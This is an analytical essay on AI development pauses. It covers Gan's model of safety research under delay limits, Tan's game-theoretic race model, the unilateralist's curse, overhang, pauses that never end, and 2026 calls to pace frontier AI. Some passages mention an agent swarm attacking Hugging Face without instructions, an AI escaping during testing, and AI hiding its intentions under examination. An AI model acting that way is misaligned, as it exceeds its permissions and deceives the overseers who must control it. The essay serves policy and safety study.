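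Gan focuses on the last of these and adds a second promise, that no stage of development will be delayed by more than a set number of months. This limit represents the lead over a rival, whose behaviour the model omits. Safety research must therefore make enough progress before the lead runs out.

In the model, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Operating a system creates a background risk of this catastrophe, and advancing to a stronger system creates a transition risk. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks by the same proportion.

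The scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so development may take at most 30 months.

Before any safety research, the final system's background risk is a rate of 2.82 a month, which would mean about a 94 percent chance of catastrophe if it lasted a month. The limit for all companies together is 0.0492 a month, or a chance of about 4.8 percent. The final system's risk is therefore 57 times the limit, and research has to halve that risk about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months.

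The research would take about 17 months, which fits comfortably into 30, but only if it is as productive as Gan assumes. At half that productivity, it would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Both can be kept only if productivity is at least 57 percent (17.2/30) of the assumed value. Even that threshold is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the system.

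### Learning first, then repeating the development path

In Gan's solution, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months and does not improve its systems. It then follows its original 18-month development path, one year late.

This is feasible because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. After a year the company has four times as much, so the research that once took half of its computing power takes an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety while development goes ahead. Under this policy, the company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results do not settle whether any policy would work.

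If productivity is at the 69 percent minimum, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. If productivity matches the assumption, the chance is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose 7.5 months of learning instead, which would reduce the loss to 4.1 percent. The chance of catastrophe would then be 8 percent instead of 2 percent, so much of the reduction in lost value would come from accepting more risk.

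The monthly limit alone does little to reduce the total risk. A company that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The 8 percent figure is lower because the policy keeps the risk far below the limit for most of that time. As Gan acknowledges, a regulator who cares about the total risk should limit that as well.

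### Judgements in place of measurements

The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the one-year lead are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from another of the project's judgements, that outside assessors enforcing a risk limit would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and calculated that, to produce this fall, a month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3 percent of all later risk. A different guess about the regime, or a different way of representing it, would have given a different productivity.

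According to Gan, nobody has measured how much risk safety research removes. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that today's models have made such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan finds this claim encouraging but too vague for a regulator to rely on. Until someone measures the reduction in risk, a regulator can't tell whether it is above the 69 percent minimum or below 57 percent, where the promises become impossible.

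The danger is just as uncertain. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although they cover different events and periods. In Gan's calculations, lowering the full-speed risk doesn't change the required productivity, but only because the limit falls with it. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and the limit stayed at 0.0492, about two halvings would be enough, which would take roughly six months.

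Gan's study is also a working paper by a single author. Gan assumes that companies obey the rules, assessors can measure risk and computing power keeps growing during the delay. Gan used AI software to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and reports checking all of its output.

The model is most useful for showing what a delay does if safety research fails and slower development only adds background risk. In the scenario, if safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Restricting researchers to older models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come late, when the systems are most dangerous.

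The proposals also differ in what happens if research is disappointing. Rules that fix how companies divide their computing power set the dates in advance, so poor research increases the danger. Under a limit on monthly risk, poor research lengthens the delay instead. If companies meet the limit by slowing down, the delay grows from 12 months at the assumed research productivity to 25 at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter, far longer than the lead allows.

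### Pausing early or late

If developers hurry and then pause, as Bostrom advises, the pause may come too late. Once the system exists, rivals may have caught up, and the people who expect to profit from a launch will be impatient. The system may also be dangerous to keep, even for study. Bostrom argues for a short pause partly because the world could become more dangerous around that time, for instance if nearly finished systems helped people make biological weapons.

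The reply is that an early pause can also be wasted, because researchers may have little to work on. Bostrom warns that if the pause seems pointless, people may be less willing to pause again when it would help more. Governments and companies could instead agree early on the conditions for a late pause and use the time before it to prepare the tests.

Gan gives a way to weigh these considerations. Provided that development afterwards follows its original course, a month of pause is worth

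(knowledge gained in the month × risk still ahead) − risk of standing still.

At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, so the first month of a pause removes more than 8 percent of the total risk ahead. The value falls as development proceeds and turns negative just before month 16 of 18. By then the existing system is dangerous to operate and little risk remains for new knowledge to prevent.

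A later pause can be better if research becomes more productive and earlier findings go out of date. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause that moves computing power from development to safety.

| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
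| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Better research tools alone do not justify waiting in this scenario, because pausing later leaves the earlier systems unprotected. Even when both conditions hold, waiting nine months gains only about three percentage points, which is small given the risk that nobody will be able to pause by then.

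The two models also differ on when the danger occurs. In Bostrom's, the risk arises only at launch, so researchers can safely examine a finished system in a laboratory. In Gan's main scenario, systems are dangerous throughout development, until the final one is complete. If the danger continued after that, late research would be worth more because it would protect everyone for longer. An engineered organism in a sealed laboratory is closer to Bostrom's assumption, while an AI system that could escape during testing is closer to Gan's.

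A limit on monthly risk can narrow the choice much further. In the last case in the table, with a limit of 0.15 a month, both promises can be kept only if the pause begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. Knowledge from an earlier pause would be too limited and too outdated to protect the final systems, and a later pause would begin after the company had exceeded the limit. The regulator would have to recognise this window of about ten weeks while development was speeding up, and stop everyone before it closed.

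## When not every developer joins the delay

No single developer can stop the others, and one that delays alone can still launch later only if nobody else launches first. The standard result in investment theory is that more uncertainty is a reason to wait. In the widget factory example, building at once was worth $600, and waiting a year to see whether the price went to $300 or $100 was worth $773. If the price will instead go to $400 or $0, building now is still worth $600, but waiting is worth $1,273, because the owner builds only if the price rises.

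That owner had no competitors. If a rival might build first and take the whole market, waiting is better at the original prices only if the chance of that is below about 22 percent. With the wider spread of prices, the limit rises to about 53 percent. Uncertainty therefore still favours waiting, but the risk that a rival will build first favours building sooner. The economist Helen Weeds found in 2002 that with enough uncertainty, both rivals may hold back.

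### Why fear of catastrophe may not stop a race

A failed factory hurts only its owner. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race in which failure would hurt everybody. Two players, such as the United States and China, are competing to launch an AI that matches human abilities. Let *V* be the value of a successful launch, *π* the chance that a launch succeeds, *D* the loss that each player suffers if it fails, and *I* the launcher's investment. In the main case, the winner takes the whole prize. Once one player launches, the expected payoffs are

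launcher: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

other player: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares launching first with being beaten. Launching first is better whenever *πV* is larger than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

With *V* = 40, *π* = 0.8, *D* = 200 and *I* = 10, the launcher expects −18 and the other player −40. Both would do better if nobody launched, since each would get 0, but launching is still 22 better than being beaten. If *D* were 2,000, the payoffs would be −378 and −400, still 22 apart. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a player launches at an expected loss because being beaten is worse. Here it runs from 12.5 to 62.5. A planner who counted both players' losses would launch only if the prize were above 112.5.

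In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently from the AI race. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AI race, a side that waits is not protected from the other side's mistake.

Tan's comparison assumes that the rival is about to launch. If each player instead believed that the other would hold back, launching would be worth −18 and holding back 0, so both would hold back. Inside the suicide region, then, launching is right only for a player who expects the rival to launch first. With a prize of 80, launching is worth 14 even to a player whose rival would never launch, although the two together lose 26. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

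An agreement needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma because each side gains by cheating, but in the suicide region, reliable evidence that the other side is holding back would be enough. Raising *D* to 2,000 extends the region up to a prize of 512.5, so it includes the prize of 80. A worse catastrophe makes a truce easier to keep once players trust it, but doesn't stop players who expect each other to race.

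In 2025, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research institute RAND similarly concluded from a model that cooperation can be stable if the harm players risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they describe the situation before a race starts, whereas in a race already under way the opponent accelerates by default. That explains why players might expect each other to accelerate, but it doesn't show that they have to expect it.

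Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A developer could post a deposit that it would forfeit if it launched without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be 2*D* to make developers as cautious as the planner. Tan admits nobody could afford that if *D* is global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example, promising the loser 44 percent would raise the two players' threshold to the planner's, and an equal split would remove any reason to launch first.

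In Tan's analysis, monitoring lets a leader take its time if it shows that the nearest rival is years away, but developers who are behind may rush desperately if it shows that a rival is about to launch. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing.

### How much time a lead provides

Tan leaves the value of waiting to future research, so the model doesn't show how long a developer with a lead can wait before delay does more harm than good, but a simple example can. A leader is six months ahead of its rival, and launching now would carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Safety research lowers that risk by 3 percent of its current level each month. The rival will launch as soon as it can, with a 40 percent risk, unless the leader has already launched.

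| What happens | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The leader launches now | 20% |
| The leader waits three months | 18.3% |
| The leader waits six months, just ahead of the rival | 16.7% |
| The leader waits longer and the rival launches | 40% |
| The rival also holds back and the leader waits a year | 13.9% |
| The rival also holds back and the leader waits two years | 9.6% |

Using the whole lead lowers the risk by 3.3 percentage points, but waiting slightly too long raises it by 23.3 points above what the leader could have achieved. A leader unsure of the size of its lead therefore has to be cautious about waiting. Planning to wait six months is better than launching now only if the chance of being overtaken is below about 14 percent. For a wait of just one month, that chance must be below about 3 percent.

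The leader can also wait longer if the rival only slows down. If the rival responds to the leader's caution by working at half speed, the lead lasts a year instead of six months. The rival could also learn from the leader's safety research. If that research reduced the rival's risk from 40 to 20 percent, being overtaken would be no worse than launching today, so the leader would no longer have to launch early to avoid it. Publishing the research could backfire if it also helped the rival build its system sooner. If the lead shrank to three months, the leader could reduce its own risk only to 18.3 percent.

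All of this assumes that a successful launch by the leader prevents the rival's launch or makes it harmless. If the rival launches anyway and its launch carries an independent 40 percent risk, the combined risk is 52 percent if the leader launches now, 50 percent if it waits six months, and 40 percent if it never launches. The safety argument for staying ahead therefore holds only if the leader can stop later launches or neutralise their effects, and other countries may find such power alarming in itself.

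### The most optimistic developer

Developers can launch a harmful technology even when they are not rivals. Suppose five developers all want what is best for the world and separately study the same harmful technology. Each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If any one of them can launch it, the most optimistic developer decides for all of them, and the chance of a launch is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With ten developers, it is about 65 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016.

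The five developers are in effect voting on whether to launch, and one vote is enough, though nobody chose that rule. If a launch needed three of the five to agree, the chance of a false launch would be below 1 percent. The curse is weaker if the developers tend to make the same mistakes, as they may if they rely on the same tests. The single-vote rule helps when the technology is good, because a false refusal would require all five to be wrong.

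A developer whose own study is favourable can correct for the unilateralist's curse by asking why the others have held back. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of being harmful, and each of five developers runs an independent study that is right nine times in ten. After one favourable study, the chance of harm is under 3 percent. If the other four studies were all unfavourable, the chance of harm is over 99 percent. This reasoning fails if the others are holding back only because their systems aren't ready.

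Each developer in a race may also believe it is more careful than its rivals, though at most one can be right. Tan shows that this belief adds a "saviour premium" to the value of launching first, equal to *D* times the difference between the two chances of success. If a player in the earlier example thinks its own chance is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.6, the premium is 40, and it would rather launch than be beaten even if the prize were worth nothing. Unlike the ordinary prize, this premium grows with *D*, so a player who fears catastrophe more has a stronger reason to hurry.

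### When the careful drop out

Voluntary restraint also changes who remains in the race. Suppose five developers have launch risks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and each is equally likely to finish first. The average risk is 30 percent. If the two most careful developers withdraw, the average rises to 40 percent, although nobody has become more reckless. This *selection effect* occurs because a delay that only careful developers join leaves the others to launch first.

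Bostrom warns that a pause could push work towards less scrupulous companies, less cooperative states or secret programmes. An exemption for national security could move it into the military, where the public would see less of it.

One response is to make restraint conditional. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that a laboratory should commit to developing no faster than it safely can, except when keeping the commitment would let a "demonstrably less cautious competitor" pull ahead. A laboratory that judges its own rivals may use the exception whenever it feels threatened, so an outside body would have to decide whether a competitor is demonstrably less cautious.

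The selection effect can also be smaller than the example suggests, because the departing developers may have been setting the pace. If the three that remain take about nine and a half months longer without them, and their risk falls by 3 percent a month, the average risk drops from 40 percent back to 30 percent. If they take longer than that, the withdrawal is beneficial.

Some support for this comes from inside the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He denies that his company, Anthropic, is trying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He claims that a responsible leader can start a "race to the top", partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practices persuaded them to choose Anthropic. He adds that this also works, though less powerfully, for a company that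 isn't in the lead.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, draws the opposite lesson from the same concessions. The case for leading is weaker if Anthropic's speed induces others to race and Anthropic could promote good practices from second place. Whether a lone delay makes a launch safer depends on how much rivals speed up in response to the leader and how closely they would follow if it slowed down, and neither writer measures these.

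### Three ways to arrange a delay

Bostrom compares three arrangements, which differ in how much of the field they cover.

| Arrangement | How long it can last | Who enforces it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leader spends its lead | Until a rival catches up | The leader itself | It ends too soon |
| A national moratorium | As long as the government keeps it | One government | Work moves abroad or into the military |
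| An international prohibition | Potentially without limit | Many states, with inspections | Secret programmes, or a ban that nobody can end |

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If the evidence of danger is very clear, that competitor may agree to stop too. The main weakness is that leads in AI are only a few months, and it isn't clear who is ahead. In the lead example, halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent takes about 23 months, much longer than such a lead. Gan's limit on delay reflects the same constraint.

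A national moratorium can provide more time if the closest rivals are in the same country. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is far behind. On that view, the United States could stop both leaders for longer than either could safely stop alone. AI Futures Project's earlier plan put an international agreement first, but its *How to pace the US frontier* also considers starting with domestic regulation. The United States has already shown some ability to hold back releases, though holding back a release for weeks is much easier than stopping development for years. According to Fortune (2026), export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks, and officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another model.

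Bostrom thinks a moratorium that officials adopt for practical reasons is less likely to last too long than one a government adopts in response to a mass movement against AI. A government could instead permit a launch once a system meets set safety standards. He considers this better in theory but doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

An international prohibition could close the gaps that a national one leaves, including military exemptions, if inspectors had enough access. Development would continue in states that refused to join, or in members' secret programmes, unless the prohibition was strictly enforced. Strict enforcement would stop development everywhere, but the prohibition might then become permanent. Bostrom also fears that the enforcement system could grow oppressive.

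He sees more promise in a limited agreement if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems come within reach. Both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centres are idle. Neither would have a lead that let it pause alone without falling behind, so only a joint pause would give them any time. A joint pause would also suit the suicide region, where each side mainly needs proof that the other has stopped.

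### Calls and agreements in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

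The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter's signers did not ask for a pause. Reece (2026) quotes their statement that society may need "the option to buy time". They wanted the means to delay, so that governments and companies could decide later whether to use them. This is an option value argument for preparing those means. No company gives up its lead by preparing them, which helps to explain why employees of rival companies could agree on the request.

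Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators with employee-like access to every leading company;
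- coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. The second and third steps need cooperation, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. He thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In the lead example, a one-year delay would lower the risk to 13.9 percent and a two-year delay would lower it to 9.6 percent, but only if the rival also delayed.

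Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them delays the danger only if it begins with public release. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

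Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not slow a race unless it leads to new rules or payoffs. The response to the Hugging Face attack fits that prediction only loosely. The attack helped persuade the head of a leading company to call for restraint, but most of what he asked for still depends on his rivals and on governments.

The proposal also raised suspicion about who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei presents an agreed slowdown as a way to gain time without losing commercial advantage or America's lead. Such a slowdown can preserve the order of the competitors, which makes it easier for the leader to accept and harder for everyone else.

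The same difficulty arises between countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists China must not overtake the United States during a slowdown and supports restrictions on its access to advanced chips. Such restrictions would give the leader more time in the lead example, but they also give China a reason to distrust the offer. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, and reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

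The US government did take smaller steps. Amodei wrote in November that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Evaluators may help show whether a company is keeping its promises, but they do not by themselves limit how fast it develops AI.

He also welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it would not prove to either country that the other has slowed down.

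In the same essay, Amodei outlined legislation for the most advanced AI that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement and to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators and had taken first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. Amodei still called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, though he said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. His domestic speed limits would bind rival American companies, which no company can do by giving up its own lead. How long the United States could keep the limits would depend on how far behind the nearest foreign developer was.

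## How a delay can remove options, and terms that guard against it

The argument for delay assumes that whoever postpones a launch can still carry it out later. But some changes that happen during a delay are hard to undo. After a long pause, a government may no longer be able to launch gradually, launch at all, or stop others from launching.

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They fall into seven groups.

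| What goes wrong | Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|
| Capacity builds up | Hardware and methods keep improving, so development restarts explosively |
| The pause doesn't end | A brief moratorium hardens into a ban, or officials keep extending it |
| Enforcement outlasts its purpose | A strong control apparatus moves society towards totalitarianism |
| Willingness to pause runs out | The pause comes too early, or people ignore a warning, nothing happens, and those who gave it lose credibility |
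| Politics turns hostile | Rules produce paperwork instead of safety; a recession makes people more hostile to one another; some campaigners turn violent; AI companies close ranks against safety researchers |
| Development continues elsewhere | Work moves abroad, underground or into the military; states compete harder or cheat |
| Other dangers continue | People wait longer for technology that could have reduced them |

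The first four groups bear most directly on whether waiting is reversible.

### Overhang

An *overhang* is unused capacity that builds up during a delay and allows a sudden advance when the delay ends. Suppose a treaty stops companies from training stronger AI systems but lets them keep buying chips and improving their methods. When the treaty ends, they can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. Systems that would have appeared over several years then appear within months, and nobody has had the chance to learn from the weaker systems before the stronger ones arrive.

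Like faster growth in general, a fast restart shortens people's exposure to each dangerous system, but it is safer overall only if the danger doesn't rise too steeply with speed. Suppose the remaining development would normally take a year, with a transition risk of 2 percent and a background risk of 6 percent. A one-year pause adds 1.2 percent of background risk and produces no learning, but it lets developers finish in three months instead of twelve, which cuts the background risk of that stage to 1.5 percent. Adding up these small risks gives a total of about 8 percent without the pause. With the pause, the total is about 2.7 percent plus the transition risk of the faster development, so the pause is safer only if that transition risk is below about 5.3 percent.

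| Case | Transition risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 2% | 8% |
| Pause; monthly danger of development rises 4 times | 2% | 4.7% |
| Pause; monthly danger of development rises 8 times | 4% | 6.7% |
| Pause; monthly danger of development rises 16 times | 8% | 10.7% |

Gan finds a similar pattern. If computing power didn't grow, a pause that taught nobody anything would only add risk. In Gan's scenario computing power does grow, so such a pause lowers total risk if it starts before about month 12.8 of the 18, and raises it if it starts later. This result assumes that the danger of advancing is proportional to speed, as in the second row of the table, whereas the worry about overhang is that danger rises faster than speed does.

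Overhang can also increase the number of people able to launch. In an Effective Altruism Forum debate, which *Debate series should we push for a pause on the development* announced for September 2023, Matthew Barnett said that the price of computing power had halved every two to three years since 1945. He also gave a very uncertain estimate that, for computer vision, the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every nine months. If both trends continued during a pause, a system that costs $1 billion to train at the start would cost $1 million in less than six years. Many more organisations could then afford it, and a treaty that covered only a few companies would no longer be enough. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause holds until dangerous systems can run on consumer hardware and nobody can control them.

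The same growth makes cheating quicker. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how growing computing power limits how long countries can sustain an agreed pause. Suppose that at the start of the pause, a country that broke the agreement would need 12 months to finish a forbidden system, and inspectors need four months to detect and stop it. If the country's computing power doubles every six months, by the tenth month of the pause it will need less than four months to finish the system. The inspectors will then be too slow to stop it, because they still need four months.

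How much overhang builds up depends on what the pause restricts. A pause that also limits chip production leaves less unused hardware, and companies may buy fewer chips anyway if they can't use them for training. On Barnett's figures, however, the cost would still fall from $1 billion to $1 million in about seven and a half years if the price of computing power were frozen, compared with about 25 years if methods were frozen. Methods are harder to restrict, because small teams can improve them and publish the results. They would probably improve more slowly if researchers couldn't test them on large systems, but nobody knows by how much.

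### A temporary pause that never ends

In the same debate, Barnett put the chance of an indefinite AI pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. The range is his personal judgement of how likely such restrictions are to come about at all, not how likely a temporary pause is to become indefinite.

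He described three ways it could happen: governments could ban advanced AI outright, extend a pause they had meant to be short, or set safety requirements so strict that nobody could meet them. He thought a temporary pause would naturally be extended. The main fear is that an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so developers could not strictly prove within six months, and perhaps not within decades, that a system was safe. People who oppose AI for other reasons, such as the loss of jobs, would also defend the pause once it existed. Overhang makes the pause even harder to end, because the longer it lasts, the larger the expected jump in capabilities at the end and the more frightening it is to lift the restrictions.

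Bostrom adds two mechanisms that could postpone a launch forever without anyone choosing a permanent ban. One is that people give much more weight to what happens now than to what happens later. He compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. Suppose the research is finished, and a launch would bring benefits of 100 in later years but 30 of disruption in the year it happens. Each year of waiting reduces the benefits by 10, so it is best to launch at once. But if officials give everything after the current year half weight, launching now is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to them, while launching next year is worth half of 90 − 30, or 30, so they postpone. They postpone again each year for the same reason, and after seven years the benefits have fallen to 30, which would only offset the disruption.

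Bostrom's other mechanism works even if everyone is consistent. A healthy 30-year-old might want several decades of ordinary life before risking a launch. By the time that person is old, other healthy people are in charge and have their own reasons to wait. A falling launch risk would not by itself cause endless postponement. Under the earlier timing formula, if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, people with 60 years left should launch once it reaches about 13 percent, whichever generation they belong to. Endless postponement happens only if each generation wants to wait several decades from its own starting point.

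Bostrom thinks competition would probably keep a delay from becoming permanent, since somebody would eventually launch. Barnett has a similar reason for doubting that a pause could last. Countries have failed to eliminate tax havens because each haven profits from staying one, and a country that broke an AI pause could profit far more. A permanent delay is therefore a greater danger when one dominant power or an international body controls the timing, which is also when a delay is best protected from rivals.

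In the original illustration, a delay that never ends is worth −10. If a delay has probability *z* of never ending and otherwise works perfectly, waiting is worth 70 − 80*z*, which is better than launching now only if *z* is below 37.5 percent. If the chance of harm is 50 percent, people would have refused the technology anyway, so a permanent delay loses only 10.

### Powers that outlast the pause

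Enforcing a delay takes more power when more people could break it. Inspectors can watch a dozen large computing centres, but if anyone could build the technology at home, the authorities would have to watch everyone.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

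Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks more than one person in a million might use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Nobody could collect all the glass, and changing people's minds wouldn't help much, since a single attacker might be enough. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5 or 10 percent.

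The two remaining measures are for each state to monitor its citizens closely enough to stop almost any attack in preparation, and for a global authority to compel states that refuse to do so. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI software looks for suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. States would have to build the system before the danger appeared, because building it would take years and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. They could leave most of its powers unused.

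These powers could themselves cause lock-in, which is a difficulty for anyone defending a delay. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way, and that even an unused surveillance system risks "turnkey totalitarianism". His paper gives no overall verdict on whether to create such powers. *AI pause will likely backfire* expresses doubt that a global AI pause could achieve its aims, and argues that enforcing one would in any case raise the risk of permanent global tyranny by an unacceptable amount.

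The liberal reply to Bostrom also gives reasons to doubt that such a state would make people safer. Governments have carried out many of the worst massacres in history, often against their own citizens. A world government would have the power to prevent catastrophes, but existing governments often fail to use the powers they have, and many subsidise pollution they could tax. A world government would also have reason to suppress rivals and develop dangerous weapons itself to stay in control. It might block protective inventions too, such as vaccines and better protective equipment against an engineered disease, which an open society with many independent researchers is more likely to find in time.

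Bostrom answers that a carefully designed system, started in calm times, could reduce the risk of tyranny because nobody would need to build a worse system in a crisis. Others reply to Barnett that states would abandon a pause before accepting a global police state. If they are right, strict enforcement is more likely to make the pause collapse than to produce tyranny.

The liberal objection is much weaker against inspecting a few large facilities than against monitoring everyone. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as having a few closely watched companies make synthetic DNA to order rather than letting anyone buy the machines. But overhang can greatly expand the monitoring needed. If the technology becomes cheap during the delay, inspectors who once visited a few computing centres may need access to ordinary businesses and homes.

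### Using up the willingness to pause

An early pause that seems pointless can make people resist a later, more useful one, as Bostrom warns. An ignored warning can do similar damage, because people trust the next warning less if no disaster follows.

Observers should trust a warning only slightly less after a year without disaster. Suppose they give a 50 percent chance that the people warning them are right, and those people predicted a 10 percent chance of disaster in the coming year. If the year passes without one, the observers should still give them a 47 percent chance of being right. The political damage comes from treating a quiet year as proof that the warning was wrong.

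A first pause could also make a second one easier, because officials would already have defined which systems a pause covers, trained inspectors and found out whether rivals complied. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a short pause in one country would help answer many of the questions about a longer global one, since political will would be greater and many more people would be working on them. Bostrom notes that even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety research, as a more acceptable alternative.

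Suppose an early pause is worth 5, a later one is worth 30, and the later one has a 50 percent chance of happening without the early one. The early pause is worthwhile unless it lowers that chance by more than about 17 percentage points. If it raises the chance to 60 percent, the early pause is worth 8 instead of 5. Nobody has measured whether an early pause on AI would make a later one more or less likely.

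### Matching the terms to the failures

In *What's in a Pause?*, David Manheim argues that supporting or opposing a moratorium means little without knowing its details. The terms of a delay determine which of these failures are likely, and each protection makes some other mistake easier to make.

| Failure | Protective term | Error it reduces | Error it can increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pause becomes permanent | Automatic expiry | False refusal | False launch |
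| Officials keep postponing | Renewal only on stated evidence | False refusal | False launch, if danger is hard to demonstrate |
| Standards keep rising | Criteria fixed in advance | False refusal | False launch, if the criteria miss a new danger |
| Overhang | Limits on chips and methods | False launch in a rushed restart | False refusal, if development can't easily resume |
| Abuse of enforcement powers | Several bodies must approve a halt | False refusal | False launch |
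| An early pause uses up willingness | Build the ability to halt and wait for a trigger | False refusal | False launch, if the trigger comes too late |

An automatic expiry date matters most when an institution can't reach a decision. The technology then stays blocked under an open-ended moratorium but launches under automatic expiry. In the next table, any decision the institution reaches is correct, and the payoffs are the same as in the original illustration.

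| When the institution is deadlocked | Open-ended, 20% chance of harm | Expiry, 20% chance of harm | Open-ended, 50% chance of harm | Expiry, 50% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of good cases, a tenth of harmful ones | 30 | 66 | 15 | 30 |
| A tenth of good cases, half of harmful ones | 62 | 50 | 35 | −10 |
| Half of all cases | 30 | 50 | 15 | −10 |

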